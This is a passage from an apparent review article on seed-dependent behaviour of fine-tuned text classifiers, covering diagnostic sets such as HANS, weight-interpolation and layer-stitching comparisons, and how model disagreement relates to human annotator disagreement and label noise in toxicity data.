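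A better test is to change the text and compare how the models' scores change. If the seed 3 model really depends on political actors and the seed 1 model does not, then deleting "parties", "government" and "European Union" should lower the seed 3 model's news score much more than the seed 1 model's. Bogaert and colleagues did not run such a test and assume that LRP is faithful enough for their purposes. Wu and Ong did delete words in order of their LRP scores, and accuracy fell much faster than when they deleted words at random, so LRP scores do contain information about what a model depends on. But Wu and Ong tested each model against its own explanation, which doesn't show whether two models with different explanations also respond differently to the same change.

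## Test sets and weight comparisons that tell patterns apart

The two toxicity models in the worked example agree on every ordinary comment and differ only on unusual ones such as "that was a damn good film". A diagnostic test set is a collection of such unusual examples. Its builder starts with two candidate patterns that produce the same labels on ordinary data, then looks for texts on which the labels would differ.

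Suppose a set contains 100 comments with a swear word but no "you". A model that depends only on swear words will label all 100 toxic, and a model that depends only on "you" will label none toxic. If a model labels 60 toxic, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may combine the two cues or use a third that nobody thought of. The set also needs comments on which the candidate patterns agree. Without them, a model that calls everything toxic would look as if it depended on swear words.

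### One hundred BERT models

HANS, the challenge set mentioned earlier, is a diagnostic set for the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). It targets models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with the labels "entailment" (the hypothesis follows), "contradiction" and "neutral". Such models are likely to learn certain shortcuts:

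- Lexical overlap: answer "entailment" if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise.
- Subsequence: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails for "the doctor near the actor danced" and "the actor danced".
- Constituent: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise. This fails for "if the artist slept, the actor ran" and "the artist slept".

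For each shortcut, HANS has five kinds of example where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the base version of BERT on MNLI 100 times. They varied only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

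All 100 models were right about 6,526 pairs and wrong about 526. Some of those 526 seem to have incorrect labels, and others require knowledge such as the length of a forearm. On the remaining 28% of pairs, some models were right and others wrong, so arbitrariness was at least 28%. Pairwise disagreement was 6.9%. The ToxiGen models, although there were only 35, had almost the same figures on new ToxiGen texts (28.6% and 6.8%), so nothing about the BERT models looks unusual so far.

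Their results on HANS were very different. The table shows accuracy on some of the examples for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut | Kind of exception | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Lexical overlap | Premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
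| Lexical overlap | Premise with a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Lexical overlap | Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor", "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase after the subject | 0% | 35% | 12% |
| Subsequence | Reduced relative clause ("The senators paid in the office danced", "The senators paid in the office") | 0% | 2% | 0% |
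| Constituent | Clause after a word such as "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Constituent | One half of an "or" sentence | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Independent errors on single examples can't produce such a spread. Accuracy on the swaps had a standard deviation of 17 points. By Jordan's formula, independent errors would produce that much variation only if the test had about five examples, and HANS has far more. A model that gets one swap wrong must therefore tend to get the others wrong too, as one would expect if it has a general way of treating them. On MNLI, by contrast, independent errors alone could produce a range of up to about 0.9 points among 100 models, most of the measured range of 1.2 points.

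Some patterns were the same for every seed. All 100 models failed on nearly all the passives that the shortcut gets wrong. They were also at least 99% accurate on passives that the shortcut gets right, such as concluding from "the authors were supported by the tourists" that the tourists supported the authors. Every model therefore almost always answered "entailment", whichever person the hypothesis said was acting. The same happened with "or" sentences and reduced relative clauses. On these sentences, BERT and the MNLI labels produced the same wrong pattern regardless of the seed, so retraining with new seeds and looking for disagreement would not have revealed the mistake.

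McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining seed also changed, and the lower agreement Sellam and colleagues measured on HANS fits this. Training length also matters. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) repeated the recipe, with its three passes through the data, and notes that more than ten passes significantly improve results on HANS. A model's reliance on shortcuts may therefore depend partly on when its training stopped.

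### The path between two models' weights

A diagnostic set works only if someone has guessed the candidate patterns. Comparing weights requires no such guess. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and drew a straight line from each model's weights to every other's:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values in models A and B. Each point on the line between them is a complete model, and its loss was measured on ordinary MNLI examples at steps of 0.1 in α. Interpolating between the models makes sense because they all started from one pretrained network, with their hidden units in the same places. A program that searches for rearranged units found none.

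If the models along the line are worse than those at its ends, a barrier separates A and B. Its height is

BH = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)) ]

Juneja and colleagues mostly use the "convexity gap", the highest barrier on any part of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.50. The middle loss is only 0.02 above the losses at the ends, but it is 0.11 above the average of the two losses beside it, so the convexity gap is 0.11.

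Lines between two models crossed no large barrier when both did well on the lexical overlap exceptions or both did badly, but lines between a good model and a bad one did cross a barrier. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by convexity gap, 12 of the 100 formed a separate cluster. They repeated the analysis with 100 models trained on QQP, the question-pair task, using PAWS-QQP, a set of questions with rearranged words, as the diagnostic test. For QQP, the table gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

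| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS lexical overlap exceptions, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6% | 42.4% |

The MNLI models seem to differ in the patterns they learned as well as in how readily they answer "entailment". Readiness may explain some of the variation, because for each shortcut, models that did better on the exceptions tended to do worse on the examples that fit the shortcut. But answering "entailment" more readily would lower accuracy on every kind of exception, and the models in the smaller cluster did worse only on the lexical overlap exceptions and tended to do better on the constituent ones.

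Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use syntax, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. On this account, the larger cluster's models can recognise a complete clause, which also exposes them to the constituent shortcut. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that used only word overlap would also fail the constituent exceptions, where hypotheses such as "the artist slept" reuse the premise's words. The models in the smaller cluster may be reacting to words such as "if" and "unless", which doesn't require syntax.

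Dividing the models into two clusters is also a simplification. Within the larger cluster, accuracy on the lexical overlap exceptions still had a standard deviation of 11 points. The split accounts for only about 30% of the variance in this accuracy, as calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary data. On MNLI the gap was half a point, which is about the smallest difference a paired test would detect between two models. On QQP, F1 on ordinary data separated the clusters more clearly than PAWS-QQP did, so those clusters may differ mainly in general quality. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference.

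The presence or absence of a barrier does not prove whether two models learned the same patterns. In the two-cue example, every point on the line from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) has zero loss, although the models at its ends learned different patterns. A barrier can also separate networks that compute the same function with their units rearranged. *BUMP* (2026) credits Theus and colleagues with showing in 2025 that separately trained transformers can be linearly connected if one accounts for a wider class of symmetries than permutations. Barriers caused by such symmetries are less of a concern for models fine-tuned from the same BERT.

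Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant. Models with different patterns can therefore belong to one connected region of the Rashomon set, even though the straight line between them leaves the set. Training does not easily move a model from one cluster to the other, however. During fine-tuning on QQP, models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but models deep inside the smaller cluster moved further in.

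The split does not appear in every model. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did much better on the lexical overlap exceptions. BERT's clusters largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) applies the method to adapters, small sets of added weights, trained in English and in other languages. For sentence inference and question answering, the English adapter already worked in the other language, and there was no barrier between the two languages' adapters. For mathematics, the adapters were not connected in this way. These results are not evidence about seeds, because the adapters differed in training language.

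### Joining the layers of different models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the place in the network where the two kinds of model part ways. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the lexical overlap exceptions. They then cut two models at the same layer and attached the upper part of one directly to the lower part of the other. If the cut comes after layer l, the joined model computes

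g_{>l}( f_{≤l}(x) )

where f_{≤l} is the lower part of model f and g_{>l} is the upper part of model g. The result is accurate only if g's upper layers can use what f's lower layers produce.

Joining two models of the same kind lowered accuracy on MNLI very little at any depth. Joining a good model to a bad one also lowered it very little up to about three quarters of the way through the network, or layer nine of BERT's 12. With later cuts, accuracy fell significantly.

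Centered kernel alignment, a statistical comparison of the layers' outputs, showed the groups diverging in the same late layers. The paper reports higher values between the groups than within them. By its own definition, higher values mean greater similarity, so it presumably plots the opposite of the score. Both methods used only MNLI data, so they can detect the difference between the groups without HANS examples, but identifying what the difference is still requires HANS.

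Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models first compute generally useful features, and that the last layers determine whether a model relies on word overlap or syntax. But fine-tuning may leave BERT's lower layers almost unchanged, which would make them interchangeable between any two of these models. Brown and colleagues also compared only the models at the extremes, and the 80 in between may not fall into two clear groups.

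### Training data that leave two rules open

Nobody knows all the patterns that fit MNLI, so some researchers have constructed training data that two known rules fit perfectly. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All were more than 99% accurate on ordinary test data, but on one out-of-distribution set their accuracy ranged from almost 0% to over 90%.

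In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler, linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules produce the right question from "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

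Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also had to repeat some statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied only those statements. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the "who doesn't sing" sentence. The others had extra clauses only at the end.

Models were trained with 50 seeds for each mixture of statements, and all of them were 100% accurate on new ambiguous questions. No seed led to the hierarchical rule when there were no centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. With a mixture, such as one with 10% simpler statements, the rule depended on the seed. Runs whose behaviour had settled were either 0% or 100% accurate on sentences where the rules give different answers.

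In many runs, accuracy on these sentences kept swinging up and down throughout training, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. Two models with different seeds may therefore differ partly because their training stopped at different points in the swing.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, the models memorised them, and with 50 or more they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. Between 5 and 20, the outcome was unstable. MNLI may be a natural example of an intermediate mixture, since some of its pairs contradict the overlap shortcut, but perhaps too few to rule it out.

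*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained classifiers to tell valid strings of brackets from invalid ones. Valid training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while invalid ones had unequal numbers. A classifier could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Diagnostic strings such as "())(" separate the two rules because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. All 270 classifiers were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On the diagnostic strings, 66 classifiers followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time.

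The number of layers and the weight decay influenced the learned rule most, so the 270 models differ in more than their seeds. But in the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the data order shifted accuracy on the diagnostic strings by over 90 points. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified these strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would have failed on ordinary strings, so these models must have used one rule for familiar strings and another for unfamiliar ones.

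Making a model larger does not necessarily make it easier to predict which rule it will learn. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the question task with 80 seeds. In models with three layers, accuracy on the diagnostic sentences clustered around 70%, and few models applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The extra layers allowed models to follow a rule consistently, but different seeds still led to different rules.

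Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some of the smaller models gave valid answers, while others, trained with different seeds, scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. The larger models all learned the format at 10%, but showed the same split when the data contained fewer questions. This is weaker evidence that seeds change which pattern a model learns, because the failed models had not found another good solution. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with 100 BERT models on models with billions of weights.

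### Behaviour compared with attributions

Diagnostic tests use only a model's output labels, so they don't depend on an attribution method's estimate of which parts of the input mattered. A tester can also work out in advance which labels each pattern would produce and give every model the same sentences. If one BERT model gets 66% of the swaps right and another gets none, they respond differently to word order, whatever their LRP scores are.

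The bracket experiment shows that looking inside a model instead can be misleading, because a component that predicts whether the model follows a rule can also interfere with that rule. Some classifiers with two or three layers had an attention head (one of the units that decide which parts of the input to combine) that tracked the nesting of ordinary strings. On the diagnostic strings, 96% of the models with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. Yet for the most common type of these heads, switching off the models' selective attention made them follow the rule more closely.

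Switching off selective attention also lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but substantially changed accuracy on the diagnostic strings. Attribution studies usually explain predictions on ordinary texts, and those explanations may be a poor guide to how a model treats unusual ones.

Diagnostic sets reveal only the differences their builders looked for, which is their main weakness. The 100 BERT models may differ in many ways that HANS does not test. A low score shows that a model gives the answers a shortcut would give, but it does not show that the model uses the shortcut.

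### Toxicity and other subjective labels

HANS, the question task and the bracket strings all have definite right answers. The closest equivalent for a subjective label is *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of 3,728 short texts for hate speech classifiers, divided into 29 functional tests that each target one ability. One test consists of non-hateful texts that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, and a model that relies on hateful phrases will mislabel them. The accuracy of four models on this test ranged from 16% to 80%, but these models differed in much more than their seed, and a model that rarely labels anything hateful would also do well on it.

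No published study appears to have run such a suite on dozens of toxicity classifiers that differ only in their seed. *DefVerify* (2024) trained hate speech models with five seeds per dataset, but its purpose was to check whether the models reflect the dataset's own definition of hate speech. *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (2021) ran the CheckList functional test suite on sentiment models based on ALBERT, a relative of BERT. One of the first five seeds performed far worse than the others, and promising results from the other four did not hold up after five more seeds. The paper calls for tests of more subjective cases.

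Fairness measurements offer indirect evidence. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned toxicity classifiers with several seeds and compared their error rates on texts about different groups. For DeBERTa-L, a large model, accuracy averaged over the two labels stayed between 79% and 80% on the HateXplain posts, while the gap in error rates related to religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Models trained with different seeds may have used religious terms differently. But the gap comes from ordinary test posts, and if few of those posts concern religion, some of the variation may be noise.

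Other results look more stable. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) trained BERT and HateBERT, a version adapted to abusive language, with four seeds. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.2 to 0.5 points on texts from the training collection and 0.2 to 2.4 points on other collections. Even 2.4 points is small compared with the 12 points for BERT on the lexical overlap exceptions. But each score covers a whole collection, so opposite changes on different kinds of text would cancel out.

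Average scores can hide disagreement on individual texts. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) varied both the pretraining seed and the seed of the output layers, and ToxiGen was the only dataset on which the scores did not depend on the seed. But the toxicity classifiers of Gomez and colleagues, which were based on a different model, gave conflicting labels to many individual ToxiGen texts.

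A diagnostic set for a subjective label could show that two models have learned different patterns even if annotators disagreed about the right answers. To find out whether a model depends on swear words or on "you", a tester needs comments for which the two patterns predict different labels, whether or not those comments are really toxic. Disagreement among annotators does make it harder to decide which pattern is better.

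## Model disagreement compared with human disagreement

Retrained models seem to disagree more about texts whose subjective labels people dispute. But they also disagree about texts that people find obvious, and sometimes agree completely about texts that divide people. This suggests that the two kinds of disagreement don't have the same source, so a developer can't assume that a text has no clear label just because models disagree about it. Whether disputed training labels make models less stable is a separate question that is harder to test.

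### One hundred models and 42 readers

In their 2026 study, accepted by Computational Linguistics, Bogaert and colleagues also compared their 100 CamemBERT models with 42 native French speakers. Twenty-six were journalism students, and the other 16 included lawyers and IT specialists. The participants decided whether each of ten short press excerpts came from a news or opinion article, and highlighted the words behind each choice in three colours to show their degree of importance.

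The table shows the votes, with the pairwise disagreement that follows from them.

| Excerpt | Readers (opinion, news) | Readers' pairwise disagreement | Models (opinion, news) | Models' pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 1 | 1, 39 | 5.0% | 0, 100 | 0% |
| News 2 | 6, 34 | 26.2% | 0, 100 | 0% |
| News 3 | 1, 38 | 5.1% | 0, 100 | 0% |
| News 4 | 2, 34 | 10.8% | 0, 100 | 0% |
| News 5 | 0, 41 | 0% | 0, 100 | 0% |
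| Opinion 1 | 42, 0 | 0% | 100, 0 | 0% |
| Opinion 2 | 42, 0 | 0% | 43, 57 | 49.5% |
| Opinion 3 | 40, 1 | 4.9% | 96, 4 | 7.8% |
| Opinion 4 | 40, 0 | 0% | 100, 0 | 0% |
| Opinion 5 | 40, 0 | 0% | 100, 0 | 0% |
| Average | | 5.2% | | 5.7% |

Some rows have fewer than 42 readers, mainly because the counts leave out answers without any highlighting.

Two randomly chosen readers disagreed about as often as two randomly chosen models, but over different texts. Nearly all the disagreement between models came from Opinion 2, which 57 models classified as news and all 42 readers called opinion. Half the disagreement between readers came from News 2, which every model classified as news.

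The ten excerpts were unusually easy for people to label. The students first labelled 60 excerpts and agreed unanimously on only 16. Bogaert and colleagues randomly drew five of each class from those 16 and showed them to the other 16 readers, so every dissenting vote in the table must come from this second group. The average of 5.2% therefore understates how much readers disagree about typical excerpts. The experiment also can't show whether models generally disagree where people do, because it left out the 44 excerpts that had divided the students. It does show that equivalent models can split almost evenly on a text that people find easy to label.

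The models' training labels came from the publishers, who had filed each article under news or opinion, and not from these readers. Disagreement among annotators in the training data therefore can't explain the models' split over Opinion 2. The split may have more to do with length, since the models trained on articles of up to 512 tokens and the excerpts were much shorter.

### Agreement about the important words

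The models agreed more about news than about opinion. Their mean correlation with the mean explanation was 0.6 to 0.8 for news (with all words included) and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. Readers instead agreed slightly more about opinion texts, though the paper plots their scores without printing the numbers. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that opinion pieces give people clear signs of subjectivity, while news has a more neutral style with fewer obvious cues.

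Readers agreed with one another more than the models did when only the most important word counted, but the gap narrowed or reversed when all the words counted. Readers typically highlighted a few long stretches and left the rest blank, whereas LRP gave some relevance to words throughout the text. The models agreed partly about these minor words, which affect the correlation only when all the words count. If each pair of explanations correlated at 0.2, the metric would be 0.43 for 42 explanations and 0.44 for 100, so the different group sizes barely affect the comparison.

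The words readers highlighted often differed from those the models weighted most, even when both assigned the same label. For News 2, readers mostly highlighted sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb *commente* ("comments"). For Opinion 1, readers highlighted verbs such as "mock" and "worry", but the models scored connecting words such as "however" and "because" highest.

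On the divided excerpt, Opinion 2, *raison* was the most important word for both the readers and the 43 models that chose opinion. Readers also regularly highlighted *Et oui* ("And yes"), which opens each of the last three sentences, and these models seemed to pick up the repetition too. Some seeds may therefore have produced models that respond to cues people use.

To compare the two kinds of explanation more directly, Bogaert and colleagues converted the LRP scores into the same four levels that readers could use (three colours and no highlighting). One method divided the range of scores into equal parts. The other gave each colour to the same number of words as readers had in that text. Both methods brought the models' agreement scores closer to the readers', and the second brought them closer than the first.

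Bogaert and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Sorting scores into a few levels creates ties, and earlier research on evaluation metrics found that ties can inflate correlations even if the things compared have not become more alike. The second version also takes the number of words in each colour from the readers, which in itself creates some of the resemblance.

### Toxic comments on which annotators agreed

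Gomez and colleagues made a similar comparison for toxicity, this time including texts that had divided people. They used two collections that record each annotator's label, Measuring Hate Speech and WikiDetox. They called a text "clear" if all its annotators had given it the same label and "unclear" otherwise. Their retrained classifiers tended to disagree more about unclear texts, even though the classifiers had learned from a single label per text, with no information about which texts had divided the annotators.

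Because the classifiers also split over many clear texts, Gomez and colleagues conclude that models add arbitrariness of their own.

That conclusion depends on how many annotators saw each text. Suppose 20% of annotators would call a comment toxic. Three randomly chosen annotators would all give it the same label 52% of the time, but ten would do so only 11% of the time. If few people label each text, a larger group would dispute some of the "clear" texts. One careless click can also make an obvious text "unclear". Both errors blur the distinction, so the real difference between disputed and undisputed texts is probably larger than the measured one. Opinion 2 is a stronger example of an undisputed text that splits models, because 16 new readers confirmed the unanimous judgement of the first 26.

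According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), Anand and colleagues found that models trained on single labels perform worse and are less confident on texts with high annotator disagreement. But the survey also cites work in which models were overconfident on contentious examples, so a model's confidence can't replace asking several people.

### How label noise can enlarge the Rashomon set

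The comparisons so far concern the texts that models label, not the labels they learn from. There is a theoretical reason to expect that noisy training labels leave more patterns open. Suppose someone randomly flips each label in a dataset with probability ρ. A model with error rate L on the original labels then has an expected error rate on the new ones of

L′ = L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

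If two models have error rates of 5% and 10%, and a fifth of the labels flip, their error rates become 23% and 26%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3. If the Rashomon set includes models within 4 points of the better model's error rate, the worse model joins it only after the flips, even though neither model has changed.

The result depends on how the set is defined. Under a fixed limit of 12% error, noise shrinks the set, because both models qualify before the flips and neither does afterwards. This limit resembles the fixed limit on training loss that Ganesh and colleagues use.

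Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, studied the version with a margin. They proved that random flips increase the variance of a model's loss, which makes its error rate harder to estimate from a limited sample. In the example, the variance for the better model rises from 0.05 to 0.18. They mainly argue that analysts respond to noisy data by choosing simpler kinds of model, and that a larger share of those models are nearly as good as the best.

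A second argument applies even if the analyst keeps the same kind of model. Semenova and colleagues define "pattern diversity" as the average share of examples on which two lists of predictions from the Rashomon set differ. (Their "pattern" is a list of predicted labels, not the features that a model relies on.) If aᵢ is the share of these lists that are right about example i, then

diversity = (2/n) Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

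This is nearly the same as pairwise disagreement, except that models with identical predictions count only once. They prove that it can't exceed

2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

where e is the lowest error any model achieves on the data and θ is the margin. With a margin of 1 point, raising the lowest error from 5% to 23% raises this ceiling from 13% to 38%.

A higher upper bound on disagreement doesn't imply that models actually disagree more. Models may make identical errors, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no corresponding lower bound.

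Semenova and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on 12 tabular datasets, using small decision trees, for which a program can list the entire Rashomon set. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, more trees entered the set as noise increased. Pattern diversity rose on most of the datasets but stayed about the same on two, perhaps because their labels were already noisy.

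The results for these trees may not apply to a fine-tuned BERT. A large network can memorise its training labels, so its training error may be close to zero with or without noise, and the ceiling then gives no information about new texts. Even when the Rashomon set is larger, different seeds may not reach different members of it. Logistic regression with weight decay, for example, reaches the same solution from every seed, however noisy the labels are.

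*Label Denoising through Cross-Model Agreement* (2023) replaced 40% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random ones. Two neural networks that differed only in their seed agreed more on examples with correct labels than on those with corrupted labels, probably because each run fits a different part of the corrupted data. This shows where the models disagree within one noisy dataset, but not how much the noise changes predictions for new examples.

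Disagreement among people also differs from random flips. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. If an annotator always objects to a certain word, for example, the variation is systematic, and a model could learn it from that annotator's labels.

Majority voting can turn systematic disagreement between annotators into label noise. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. Most annotators in one group find the phrase offensive and most in the other do not, so the sentences receive opposite labels.

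Suppose 60% of annotators always find a particular phrase offensive and the others never do. If a new group of three annotators labels each comment containing the phrase, the majority vote will be "not offensive" for about 35% of the comments. If the same three people label them all, every comment gets the same label. Annotators disagree equally in both cases, but the training data are noisy only in the first. A dataset's overall rate of annotator disagreement is therefore a poor measure of how much noise its aggregated labels contain.

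### Annotators, labels and seeds

Chance or a developer's choices can affect a model's prediction through the annotators recruited, the labels they produce and the seed used in training. Here are invented toxicity probabilities for one comment, with two groups of annotators, two rounds of labelling per group and two seeds per round.

| Annotators | Round of labels | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
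| Group A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Group A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Group B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The variance of all eight numbers is 0.06, which splits into three parts:

total (0.06) = between groups (0.04) + between rounds within a group (0.01) + between seeds within a round (0.01)

A developer who has only group A's first round of labels will see only the last part, a sixth of the total, no matter how many seeds they retrain with. The real proportions are unknown for toxicity classifiers, but in Miller and Blume's medical models, drawing a new training sample changed predictions more than changing the seed did, which suggests that seeds may be the smaller part.

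Labels depend on the choice of annotator even when the annotators are language models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several language models as annotators of BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. Any two of them gave conflicting labels to about 10% to 20% of the samples. The paper cites evidence that people disagree more than language models on safety tasks, and estimates that relabelling the collection with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The predictions of a model trained on the new labels might change by more or less than this.

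The effect of redrawing the labels has a name of its own. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, consider events that are partly a matter of chance, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The dataset records one outcome for each person, but other outcomes were possible and would have led to a different model. They define the "regret" for a person with features x as the variance of the predicted probability over such alternative datasets:

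regret(x) = Var[ f_D′(x) ]

Here D′ contains the same people as the original dataset, but with outcomes redrawn from their true probabilities, and f_D′ is the model trained on D′. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the practical method uses a model's estimates. It trains a model, draws new labels from its predicted probabilities, trains again on those labels, and repeats this many times. The variance of the resulting predictions is the estimated regret.

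In a simple case of logistic regression, where n people have the same features and the same probability p, regret is approximately p(1 − p)/n. For 100 people with a probability of 0.5, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 25 people, it doubles to 10 points. With 100 people and a probability of 0.9, it is 3 points. Predictions are therefore least certain for small groups whose probability is near 0.5.

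George and colleagues found that regret was very unevenly distributed across 13 million American home-loan records. For 98% of the loans, it was below 0.0001, equivalent to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest value was 0.022, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

Redrawing the labels changes a logistic regression even when changing the seed does not. For a neural network, George and colleagues' method would measure the effects of the redrawn labels and the seed together unless every retraining used the same seed.

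Apparently, no one has applied the measure to text classifiers trained on subjective labels, where developers could observe alternative labels directly instead of simulating them. George and colleagues point out that nobody can offer the same person the same past loan again. A developer can, however, show the same comment to new annotators. The new annotators may hold different views from the old ones, so the experiment would have to control who they are.

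### The experiment that is missing

Researchers would have to vary how much human annotators disagree, and train several models with different seeds at each level of disagreement, to test whether disputed labels make seeds matter more. No published experiment seems to do both.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, came close to comparing model disagreement with human disagreement. They fine-tuned a model with about 395 million weights to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support request. Four seeds gave accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9% on the original data, yet a new seed changed about 9.5% of the decisions. In one of several tests with corrupted training labels, they replaced a fifth of the labels with the option that models most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and 13.9% of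 the decisions differed from those of a model trained on the original labels.

Khan and Misri trained only one model on each corrupted dataset, so they could not measure how much models trained on the same noisy labels disagree, or show that the noise made training less stable. The original labels also came from a language model, not from people. Their test results do fit the general link between disputed texts and unreliable predictions. The model was wrong on 39.9% of the items where a second labelling model disputed the official label, compared with 12.2% of the others. But the disputed items made up only 3.5% of the test set, and some of their official labels may have been wrong.

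The Llama 2 experiment with flipped labels repeated training with different seeds, and its three runs reached very different accuracies. But the labels were flipped at random, and the runs' individual predictions were not compared.

A suitable experiment could start with texts that many people have labelled. Researchers would build several training sets from these texts, for instance by taking majority votes of three, nine and 27 annotators, and train perhaps 20 models on each set with different seeds. Disagreement between pairs of models trained on the same set would measure the effect of the seed, and comparing the sets would show whether noisier votes increase it. Repeating the procedure with new draws from the same annotators, and then with a different group, would separate the effects of the seed, the draw and the group.

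### Using seeds as stand-ins for annotators

Many datasets publish only one label per text. If models trained with different seeds disagreed in the way annotators do, a developer could use the models to recover the missing disagreement. Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) proposed this in *SeedBERT*. They trained several copies of BERT on the same aggregated labels, changing only the random initial weights of the output layer. They treated each copy as one annotator and used the majority vote as the prediction.

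The idea came from an experiment with 500 clips from video reviews, each rated by five people. Annotators mostly agreed about which emotions were present (Cohen's kappa of 0.71) but agreed less about which was strongest (0.41). Sampath and colleagues suspected that people were attending to different parts of what the speaker said, so they asked annotators of another 60 clips to highlight the words behind their choice. People who chose opposite emotions, such as happiness and anger, did highlight different words, but those who chose similar emotions, such as anger and disgust, highlighted the same ones.

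Annotators of hate speech also often respond differently to the same words. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive" in HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. In 73% of the annotator pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have disagreed about how bad the words were rather than which words mattered. Models that attend to different words would imitate this kind of disagreement poorly.

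SeedBERT's test results do not settle the question either. It averaged 30.8% accuracy at choosing among six emotions, compared with 20.4% for a single BERT, but combining several models often improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to annotators. As evidence that the method recovers annotators' ratings, Sampath and colleagues give one example in which the predicted distribution is close to the real one, but no measurement over the whole dataset. They also observe that some copies of the model favoured particular emotions, and compare this to personal bias. With only 500 examples and such low accuracy, this tendency could equally be left over from the random initial weights.

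Majority voting can remove human disagreement from the training labels, and changing the seed can't restore it. Suppose that two fifths of annotators consistently find a certain kind of joke toxic and every majority vote goes against them. Every such joke is then labelled "not toxic", so models with different seeds may all learn this rule and agree perfectly, even though two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 48% of the time.

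Models can also disagree on examples that most people would agree on. The two models in the worked example disagreed about "that was a damn good film", which most people would immediately recognize as harmless.

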